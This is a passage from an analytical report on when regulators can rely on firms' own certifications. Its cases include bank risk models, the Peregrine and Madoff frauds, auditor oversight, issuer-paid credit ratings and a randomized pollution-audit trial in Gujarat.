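JPMorgan's internal investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated partly by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look much calmer than they were. The Basel Committee had anticipated this kind of mistake in 1996, when it listed a computer "dividing by 250 when it should be dividing by 225" among the possible causes of a breach. A Senate subcommittee later criticized the bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for failing to question a model that cut reported risk so sharply.

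The old model would not have predicted a loss of $6.2 billion either, because VaR estimates the loss on a bad day, and these losses built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly. But it would have kept showing that the office was over its limit, and somebody would have had to approve an exception or tell the traders to cut back. The annual back-test was too slow to help much, because the new model had been running for only about two months when the heavy losses began.

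This case differs from those in the three studies because the warning came before the losses. A supervisor could have seen without a year of data that the bank's reported risk had halved while its positions had not. The supervisor could have required the bank to run both models side by side for a few months and explain the difference.

### Why loans are harder to check than trades

Back-testing works for trading because banks get a new result every day and the test concerns fairly ordinary bad days. Defaults are much rarer, and a bank has to wait a year to see whether a one-year estimate was right.

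Suppose a supervisor follows 100 borrowers with the safest German loans for a year, and that they default independently. If the bank's estimated default rate of 0.06% is right, there is a 94% chance that none will default. If the true rate is 0.53%, almost nine times as high, the chance is still 59%. The supervisor would therefore learn very little from a year without defaults. With 10,000 borrowers, the supervisor would expect six defaults in the first case and 53 in the second, so the error would be obvious.

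Behn and his colleagues had this advantage because they could pool 237,985 observations of model-based loans from many banks. Supervisors assessed models one at a time, with data on far fewer loans for each. Regulators recognize the problem, and BIS's *Credit risk* (2026) includes guidelines on validating models for loans that rarely default. Supervisors have even less data on an event that has never happened.

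Plosser and Santos also note that the credit rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. A supervisor could demand changes or withdraw its approval, but a bank with poor default estimates faced no automatic increase in its capital requirement like the one for VaR breaches. They suggest that regulators need ways to give banks an incentive to report accurately.

### The case for internal models

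Despite these problems, returning to the fixed charges of 1988 would have serious drawbacks. When every company loan requires the same capital, a bank can earn more by choosing riskier borrowers, who pay higher interest, without holding extra capital. Internal models were meant to stop this, and they had some of the intended effect. Behn and colleagues found that banks with internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low default estimates. But those estimates were the furthest below actual default rates. The extra lending may still have benefited the economy, and the study doesn't try to weigh that benefit against the added risk.

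Banks also know more about their borrowers than a supervisor can, since a loan officer may have dealt with a company for years. In the German evidence, approved models ranked borrowers well, which suggests that this knowledge is useful even if the resulting capital requirement is too low.

Supervisors could write the models themselves, which would make it harder for banks to choose favorable assumptions. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem. Banks would learn which borrowers were riskier than the official model estimated and lend more to them. Supervisors had also already approved the bank models that produced the low estimates.

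### A floor under the results

In December 2017, the Basel Committee decided to keep internal models but limit how much they could reduce a bank's required capital. Its output floor requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets (the sum of its loans and other assets, each multiplied by its risk weight) to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The committee also raised the lowest default probability that banks can use for companies from 0.03% to 0.05%, and stopped banks from estimating their own loss rates on loans to large companies.

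The floor applies to the whole bank, but the earlier example shows roughly what it does. With a standard risk weight of 100%, the bank would need at least €5.80 million for its €100 million loan. If it reported a 0.5% chance of default when the true chance was 1%, the floor would raise its capital from €5.57 million to €5.80 million, still well short of the correct €7.39 million. If it reported 0.1%, the floor would raise its capital from €2.37 million to the same €5.80 million.

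The floor mainly limits very low estimates, which were the least accurate ones in Germany, and does little about moderate understatement. It doesn't depend on a supervisor proving that a model is wrong. Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by reporting still lower risk. But a bank whose borrowers really are that safe must also hold the extra capital, and may lend to riskier borrowers instead, which was the original problem with fixed charges.

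Governments have adopted the floor at different speeds. The EU's took effect in January 2025 at 50% and is scheduled to rise to 55% in 2026, then in further steps to 72.5% in 2030. In January 2025, the UK delayed its version until January 1, 2027.

The US already had a stricter limit in the Dodd-Frank Act, where an amendment by Senator Susan Collins prevents large banks from using internal models to go below the minimum capital requirements that apply to banks generally. In 2023 regulators proposed barring large banks from using internal models for credit risk, but they never finalized that plan. On March 19, 2026, they proposed new capital rules for banks of all sizes, according to an article by the law firm Simpson Thacher on Columbia Law School's blog.

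## Outside reviewers who depend on the firm they review

A floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. A more common remedy is to have an outsider check the firm's work. But outsiders usually depend on the firm, which may choose them, pay them or supply the documents they examine, and any of these can undermine the check.

### Forged statements at Peregrine Financial

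Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker based in Cedar Falls, Iowa, had no say in who examined it. The NFA, the futures industry's SRO, did the examining, but it relied on bank records that passed through the firm. Brokers must keep customers' money in separate accounts, and in July 2012 Peregrine told NFA examiners that it held more than $220 million for customers. It had about $5.1 million, according to a complaint the CFTC (2012) filed that month.

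Peregrine's owner, Russell Wasendorf, had the statements from U.S. Bank delivered to him personally. farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication on farm economics, describes how he changed the figures with a scanner and Photoshop. He also replaced the bank's return address with that of a post office box he had rented in Cedar Falls. Auditors normally guard against forged statements by writing to the bank to confirm the balance, but their letters went to Wasendorf's post office box, and he wrote the replies. He later confessed to forging records for almost 20 years.

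Electronic confirmation ended this. After MF Global, a much larger broker, failed in October 2011 with customer money missing, the NFA switched to an online service that sends the auditor's request straight to the bank. It told brokers it would require the service in all future audits, according to slides by Fox (2012), whose company runs it. The NFA was bringing Peregrine onto the system when Wasendorf attempted suicide on July 9, 2012, leaving a confession. A court sentenced him to 50 years in prison and ordered him to pay more than $215 million in restitution, according to Finance Magnates' *US Authorities Ban PFG Auditor Permanently One Year After Firm Failure*.

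The NFA's public directors hired a consulting firm, Berkeley Research Group, to find out why the examinations had failed. Its investigators collected more than 190,000 documents and interviewed 32 people. According to the National Futures Association (2013), they concluded that the examiners had competently carried out the required steps, but that Wasendorf had fooled them with convincing forgeries. The investigators made 21 recommendations, such as training examiners to be more skeptical and checking the qualifications of brokers' outside auditors more closely. Peregrine had chosen a sole practitioner as its auditor, and the CFTC later banned her permanently.

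The NFA commissioned this review of its own work, so it is not fully independent evidence. The consultants reported that nobody had complained or tried to blow the whistle, but Fox lists a 2009 tip in which someone anonymously asked the NFA to check Peregrine's bank information. Fox isn't neutral either, because he was promoting a product that would have caught the fraud. If he is right, the NFA had good reason to contact the bank directly three years before the collapse. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the NFA's senior managers kept their jobs, though four gave up a year's bonus.

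The daily bank confirmations that followed are a better safeguard than a more skeptical examiner, because software sends an alert if a bank's figure differs materially from the broker's. A broker could now hide missing money only with the bank's help or by misstating what it owes its customers. But this safeguard works only when an independent party knows the answer and the answer is a single number.

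Fischer's 2015 law review note, *Dodd–Frank's Failure to Address CFTC Oversight of Self-Regulatory Organization Rulemaking*, argued that the CFTC had neither the resources nor a strong enough legal mandate to supervise the NFA well. He found that 94% of the rule changes the NFA proposed from 2003 to 2012 took effect without modification, and concluded that the CFTC was probably either not examining the proposals properly or doing so in private. Private review could explain the figure, because an SRO that discusses its drafts with its supervisor should rarely need to change them later. The figure also does little to explain the Peregrine case, where the rules on customer money were clear but the examiners failed to notice that the firm was breaking them.

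### Audit firms that reviewed one another

Public companies hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts, so someone needs to check the auditors. After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, the US profession took this on itself through its trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Any firm that audited SEC-registered companies eventually had to undergo a peer review every three years.

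An audit firm due for review could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, go to an association of accounting firms, or choose another audit firm to review it. Almost all chose another firm. The AICPA barred two firms from reviewing each other. Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers to see whether the firm had a sound system of quality control and followed it. They did not redo any audits, so a firm could hide problems by tidying its paperwork and coaching its staff. The profession's oversight board admitted in 2002 that many people saw the system as "clubby".

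Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether the verdicts nevertheless told clients anything useful. They collected 1,001 opinions issued between 1997 and 2003 and counted how many SEC-registered clients each audit firm gained and lost over the next 12 months:

| Reviewer's opinion | Audit firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
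|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 4.9% | 29.3% |

The opinions had no significant link with client gains and losses in the year before they came out, which suggests that clients were not just reacting to problems they already knew about. Clients also responded to weaknesses they could not have seen, such as poor internal monitoring, but not to those they could have spotted in the published accounts. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have had a client whose misleading accounts led to SEC enforcement. Only 41 firms received a bad opinion, but the results were much the same without them.

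The reviews were informative, which is a better result than their critics would have predicted. But the study shows only that reviewers could tell better firms from worse ones. They could have done that while being too lenient with everyone, just as German banks' models ranked borrowers well but predicted too few defaults. Only 4% of firms received a bad opinion, so Hilary and Lennox could not rule out that reviewers had missed serious problems.

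They also excluded Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and inflated its profits with Andersen's approval. Deloitte, one of Andersen's main competitors, had reviewed Andersen and given it a clean opinion, but the review ended as the Enron scandal was breaking. Excluding a firm whose clients were leaving for reasons unrelated to the review made statistical sense, but it removed the review system's most important failure from the data.

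The study also offers some evidence about letting a firm choose its reviewer. Reviewers gave more favorable opinions to firms they did not compete with, such as those more than 50 miles away. Whether rivals were too harsh or other reviewers too lenient, a firm could improve its chances of a favorable opinion by choosing a reviewer from out of town. The 14 teams that the AICPA appointed gave harsher opinions than other reviewers, though 14 is a very small sample.

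### A public inspector for auditors

Enron's collapse in late 2001, followed by an even larger accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, ended peer review for firms that audit public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them. The SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms no longer choose or pay their reviewers, although companies still choose and pay their auditors.

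The effect of inspections in the US is hard to measure because they began at about the same time as many other reforms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) instead compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The PCAOB must inspect every auditor of a company registered with the SEC, including foreign auditors, but some governments, such as China's at the time, refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors exposed to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

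Countries that keep out American inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, but results were similar before inspections started, which makes this explanation less likely. The benefit also appeared in countries that had their own audit regulator. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied clients in 55 countries. These clients were not listed in the US, so the PCAOB had no authority over them. Their audits also improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors, so the auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general.

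Two studies of American companies reached similar conclusions. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticized an audit firm's testing of internal controls, the firm later reported more weaknesses in its clients' controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices moved more in response to unexpected earnings after public oversight of auditors began, as one would expect if investors trusted the reported earnings more.

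Together these studies make a good case that public inspection improves audits, but none of them directly compares it with peer review. Lamoreaux's study compares foreign auditors with and without PCAOB inspections, so it doesn't show whether a public inspector is better than a private one.

In one important way, the PCAOB is also more secretive than the peer review system it replaced. The AICPA published its reviewers' opinions immediately. By law, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential for 12 months and can publish them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. On September 1, 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms from two earlier reports. The delay gives firms a strong incentive to fix their problems, but it denies clients the kind of information they used under peer review.

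Firms can also undermine inspections by a public body. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG learned from PCAOB staff leaks which of its audits the board would inspect, and some of its partners revised the paperwork for those audits. Former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired helped obtain the information. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

### Audit oversight in 2026

The PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it in 2025 but has become weaker. The SEC has since removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). CFO Dive reported that the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US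 Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

Over the same period, the Big Four audit firms' inspection results improved. Inspectors record a deficiency when they think a firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. They found deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). At the next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, the 2025 rates were still 34% and 33%.

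CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of 17%. The PCAOB had welcomed the previous year's improvement with a press release and a staff study of the causes, but it said little about this much bigger one. The firms may have improved, perhaps because of earlier criticism, or the inspectors may have become more lenient. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the audits. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspectors had not stopped looking for problems altogether.

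The PCAOB has also been relaxing its rules on how audit firms check themselves. In 2024 it adopted a quality control standard that required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their systems. In June 2026 it proposed dropping that requirement (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September the board voted for amendments that ease the standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the amendments on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

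The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts deserve the most attention. He told an advisory group that this could let the board inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Relying on these assessments could also direct inspectors away from problems a firm has missed or prefers not to disclose, unless they continue to choose some audits at random.

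A second rollback would exempt more companies from having an auditor test their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to assess these controls themselves. Larger companies must also have their auditor test the controls and give an opinion. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold for the auditor's test from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion. Newly listed companies would be exempt for five years, even if they were worth more than $1 trillion.

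The SEC's proposal would exempt about 1,700 more companies, or 27% of all public companies, from having an auditor test their controls, according to Umesh (2026) in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. Many smaller companies are already exempt. Law professor George Georgiev (2026) told the SEC that about 81% of the US companies the agency had analyzed would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their controls. All of them would still have to assess their own controls and report the results to investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). Most public companies would therefore go back to certifying their own controls.

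Companies have long complained about the cost of these tests, and audit firms have more than $400 million in fees at stake. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that small companies that were already exempt saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But those that failed to disclose weak controls, and so left them unfixed, earned an estimated $719 million less as a result. The second figure depends on more assumptions than the first, and it comes from much smaller companies than those the SEC now wants to exempt. The proposal was still pending in November, when SEC staff were holding meetings about it, according to the SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026).

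### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a bond is to default. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the issuer, the company or government that sells the bond. An issuer that expects a low rating from one agency can take its business to another.

The big agencies made this change at different times, so their ratings can be compared before and after. Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed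 from Moody's. The increase came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. The study doesn't compare the ratings with later defaults, so S&P may have been too strict before, but the pattern is hard to explain without the fees.

The consequences were much worse in the market for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle loans or bonds and divide the income into slices. Investors in the top slice get paid first, so it usually received the highest rating, AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (John Griffin and Dragon Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs from before the financial crisis and found that a leading agency often rated a larger share of a CDO AAA than its own model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down.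 CDOs with larger upward adjustments from the model were later downgraded more severely.

Having investors pay would create other problems. Ratings leak easily, so many investors would use them without paying, and those who already own a bond want it rated highly. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a different solution, Senator Al Franken's amendment to have a board choose the agency that first rated each new CDO or similar product. The final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up an assignment system.

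### A randomized trial of auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat, in western India, has tested something close to Franken's idea on polluting factories rather than bonds. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the customer.

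Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half for the new rules, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
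- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers sent technicians to these plants too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did. A large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had made up their numbers.

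Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest or incompetent auditors with better ones.

The plants also cut their emissions, by about 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollutants, compared with plants under the old rules. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations. Better audits would probably have reduced emissions less if the regulator had not had those powers.

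This is stronger evidence than the financial studies provide, because the plants subject to the new rules were chosen at random. It also shows how bad a reviewer can become when it depends on its customer. But the trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random and how much from the fee or the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements were possible because a technician could return within weeks and measure the same chimney. The auditors also didn't need deep knowledge of the plant. A bank's auditor may take years to understand the business, and that knowledge would be lost if a regulator assigned a new auditor at random every year.

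Gujarat made random assignment of auditors part of its regular system in 2015. In a separate trial, the same four researchers had the regulator's own staff inspect randomly chosen plants about twice as often. They reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that this barely improved compliance. The regulator was already using what it knew to send inspectors to the worst polluters, and on the extra visits inspectors mostly found violations too small for the regulator to punish.

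## When self-certification held up in finance, and when it failed

The Gujarat trial and most of the financial reforms each changed several rules at once, so no single case can show which safeguard matters most. Economic theory offers one way to separate the safeguards' effects, starting with how strict a private regulator would be if it cared only about its members.

### Why an SRO might enforce its rules weakly

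*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) concluded that such an SRO would investigate fraud less often than customers would want. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) explains the reasoning with an example. A customer hires a broker to make an investment, and only the broker sees how well it does. A dishonest broker can report a poor result and keep the difference. To prevent this, the customer can rely on the SRO to investigate and fine liars, or can promise the broker enough of the profit that lying isn't worthwhile. Fines are cheaper for the customer, but they work only if the SRO investigates often enough.

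An SRO that rarely investigates therefore forces customers to pay its member brokers more. In the model, the higher fees keep the brokers honest, so weak enforcement raises prices without causing fraud. Anyone who judged the SRO by its lack of scandals would think it was doing well.

The threat of government investigations changes the SRO's choice. Van Koten and Ortmann calculated the payoffs for a case in which an investigation costs the government four times as much as it costs the SRO. If the government stays out, the SRO does best by investigating 32% of the poor results that brokers report, which gives its members a payoff of 17 and customers 7. If the government can add its own investigations, the SRO has to consider how it will respond:

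| SRO investigates | Government then investigates | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 0% | 11 | 13 |

The self-regulatory organization (SRO) now does best by investigating 67% of poor results, just enough to keep the government from stepping in to investigate. The government never investigates anyone, but the threat that it might has doubled the SRO's effort.

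A supervisor that rarely intervenes is hard to judge, as with the CFTC's unused economic purpose test. Watching how firms respond when the threat of intervention changes is more informative. ErisX dropped its football contracts when a ban was imminent, while Kalshi went ahead with sports contracts under a more permissive commission.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the theory on 168 people in a Prague laboratory because they saw little evidence on whether the threat works in practice. One person in each pair played the SRO and the other played the government. At first, fewer than half the pairs made the choices the theory predicts. By the last few of the ten rounds, 50% to 60% did, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. But the players could see a table of everyone's payoffs, whereas a real SRO has to guess what its supervisor will tolerate.

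A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can also weaken discipline from customers. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that an SRO's investigations can replace the penalties customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere. This can leave the SRO's members better off and customers worse off.

### Whether competition makes exchanges strict

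Paul Mahoney (1997), a law professor, offered a more optimistic theory. He argued that exchanges have strong reasons to write good rules on disclosure and manipulation because they compete for investors, who value such rules. He thought policymakers in the 1930s had rejected this view on very poor evidence, and that exchanges had probably regulated markets better than government agencies would.

The history of manipulation is hard to reconcile with this. In a corner, for example, a trader buys both futures and most of the available grain, so that people who have promised to deliver grain must pay whatever he asks. Pirrong (1995), in *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges*, examined 10 exchanges and found that they took few or no measures against manipulation before laws banned it. He argues that members tend to ignore the harm to customers who would keep trading anyway, and to people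 who rely on the exchange's prices. Exchanges may also face little competition, and their members find it hard to act together.

Mahoney and Pirrong disagree less than these papers suggest. In the later *Exchanges*, Pirrong accepts that exchanges are good at reducing trading costs, but argues that they do badly when a useful rule would shift a lot of money from some members to others, as rules against manipulation and fraud often do. In *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets*, Mahoney would let exchanges write many more of the rules but keep the SEC as an enforcement agency, because governments have a "clear advantage in investigating and punishing wrongdoing".

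Governments don't always use that advantage. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* quotes CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton as saying that the agency had won only one manipulation prosecution in 35 years. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many manipulations there were, but one successful prosecution in that time can't have deterred many traders.

### When a false certificate pays

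These arguments all depend on the same comparison. A firm that cares only about money gains from a false certificate when:

gain > chance of detection × loss on detection

The right-hand side is the expected punishment. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters about as much as a certain loss of $100. For a firm, the loss includes fines, lost customers, and any of the gain it has to give back.

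Estimating the chance of detection is difficult because undetected frauds leave no record. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. From late 2001, journalists, investors and new auditors examined its former clients much more closely. The researchers compared how often frauds that began before then were discovered at these companies and at others. They estimate that in normal times only about a third of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The true share may be lower, since even the closer scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The "frauds" they counted are mostly allegations that companies settled or accounts that companies had to correct.

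Suppose an exchange would earn $10 million from a contract that it knows breaks the rules. If the chance of detection were one in three, only a loss of more than $30 million would deter it. At the ends of the confidence interval, that threshold would be about $42 million or $22 million. If the chance were one in ten, the loss would have to exceed $100 million.

A high chance of detection is not enough to deter misreporting if the firm loses little when caught. The 1996 back-testing rules, for example, would usually expose a bank that understated its trading risk by 20%, but the penalty did little more than correct the error.

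Raising the penalty seems cheaper than hiring more inspectors, but Stigler points out that a thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. A supervisor whose only serious sanction is to close an exchange has no proportionate penalty for a moderately misleading certificate, and may be reluctant to close the exchange.

The more false certificates a firm files, the more likely it is to be caught. If each one has a one-in-ten chance of detection, independently of the others, a firm that files 20 has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. This should restrain a firm that certifies products every week, if being caught once would lose it a lot of future business. It also gives a dishonest firm a reason to lie only on the few occasions when it would gain the most.

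Losing its reputation can be the loss that keeps a certifier honest, but only if the certifier cares enough about future income. Stolper describes a model by Roland Strausz in which this condition applies even though buyers always discover an inflated certificate afterwards and the certifier goes out of business. For example, a certifier that earns $5 million a year might be offered $20 million for one false certificate. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, its business is worth $50 million and it does better financially by refusing. At 50% a year, the business is worth only $10 million and it does better by accepting.

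In practice, customers often can't leave so easily. Barnett (2011) argues in *Intermediaries Revisited* that established certifiers, such as the big rating agencies, are hard to replace because a new competitor needs years to build a reputation. They can therefore cut their effort to just above the level at which customers would switch. Certifiers used to limit this temptation by organizing as nonprofits, partnerships or firms owned by their members, but most of those in finance have since become ordinary companies.

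Courts can also add to the loss. Yadav (2019), in *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets*, argues that exchanges invest too little in oversight and makes a case for holding them liable. In December 2017, a federal appeals court had already allowed investors to pursue a class action against several well-known stock exchanges.

The inequality describes a firm that knows its certificate is false. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error in 2012 looks more like carelessness, and many of the German loan officers may have believed their low default estimates. A larger expected loss would still give such firms a reason to check their work, but it can't deter a mistake nobody has noticed.

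### How the SEC missed Madoff

Government agencies can also miss fraud, even though they have no members to protect. The SEC was mainly responsible for the largest failure to check a firm's claims in modern US finance. Bernard Madoff claimed to earn steady profits for his clients by trading stocks and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

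*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general, reports that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008. One of them, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The agency conducted two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's advisory business, but it never confirmed with an independent source that he was making the trades.

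The SEC came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for banks and brokers, but they got them from Madoff instead of from the company. Examiners later drafted a request to the NASD for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review. In another examination, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades reported no activity in his account for the period in question. The official who received the reply did nothing about it.

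The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) repeated parts of the examinations with outside data and concluded that the right records would have exposed the fraud. Inspector General David Kotz found no evidence that bribes, friendships or senior officials had influenced the staff. The examiners were inexperienced, looked for the wrong offense, and accepted implausible answers. Their visits also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him.

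The brokers' self-regulator also failed to catch Madoff's fraud, although NASD and later FINRA examined his brokerage business at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. FINRA had a better excuse than the SEC, because it had no authority over investment advice and its review, *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009), found no sign that it had received complaints about the scheme. But the review also criticized FINRA's "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms".

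FINRA had no such excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, whose firm sold certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. Bowsher and colleagues report that at least five sources warned the NASD between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent. One was the SEC's Fort Worth office, which sent a five-page letter explaining why the returns were too good to be true. NASD staff in Dallas cut their inquiry short because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities. Stanford's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion when the SEC closed the program in February 2009.

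### Six conditions compared

The theory and the cases together suggest six conditions under which it should be safer to rely on a firm's word:

1. **Visible failure:** failures show soon, and people can trace them to the firm.
2. **Own loss:** the firm bears much of the loss if it is wrong.
3. **Clear standard:** the standard is settled enough for someone to prove a certificate false.
4. **Outside evidence:** the checker has evidence that doesn't pass through the firm.
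5. **Power to stop:** the supervisor can stop the product or the firm, and sometimes does.
6. **Independent checker:** the industry doesn't control the checker's board or pay.

No study has tested these conditions together. The list is a synthesis, and the ratings below are judgments about the cases in the preceding sections. The "firm" is whoever makes the claim, such as an exchange, a bank or a polluting factory. The "checker" is the supervisor, SRO or outside reviewer that is supposed to test the claim.

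| Case | Visible failure | Own loss | Clear standard | Outside evidence | Power to stop | Independent checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary futures contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No known major failure |
| Bitcoin futures, 2017 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No serious harm by late 2018 |
| Sports and election contracts | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Market grew before courts ruled |
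| Nasdaq dealers before 1996 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Failed |
| Brokers with misconduct records | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Useful records, slow response |
| Banks' loan models | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Risk understated |
| Banks' trading models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Worked until capital was short |
| Peregrine Financial | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Failed |
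| Madoff and the SEC | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Peer review of auditors | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Informative, but passed Andersen |
| Public inspection of auditors | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Audits improved |
| Ratings paid for by issuers | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Inflated |
| Gujarat, plant hires auditor | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Failed |
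| Gujarat, auditor assigned | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much more honest |

Outside evidence and an independent checker seem to matter most in combination. The NASD had every Nasdaq quote but was too close to the dealers to investigate them. The SEC was independent of Madoff but relied on his documents. Ordinary futures and the reformed Gujarat audits had both safeguards and did well. But they also met most of the other conditions, so the table can't isolate the effect of these two safeguards.

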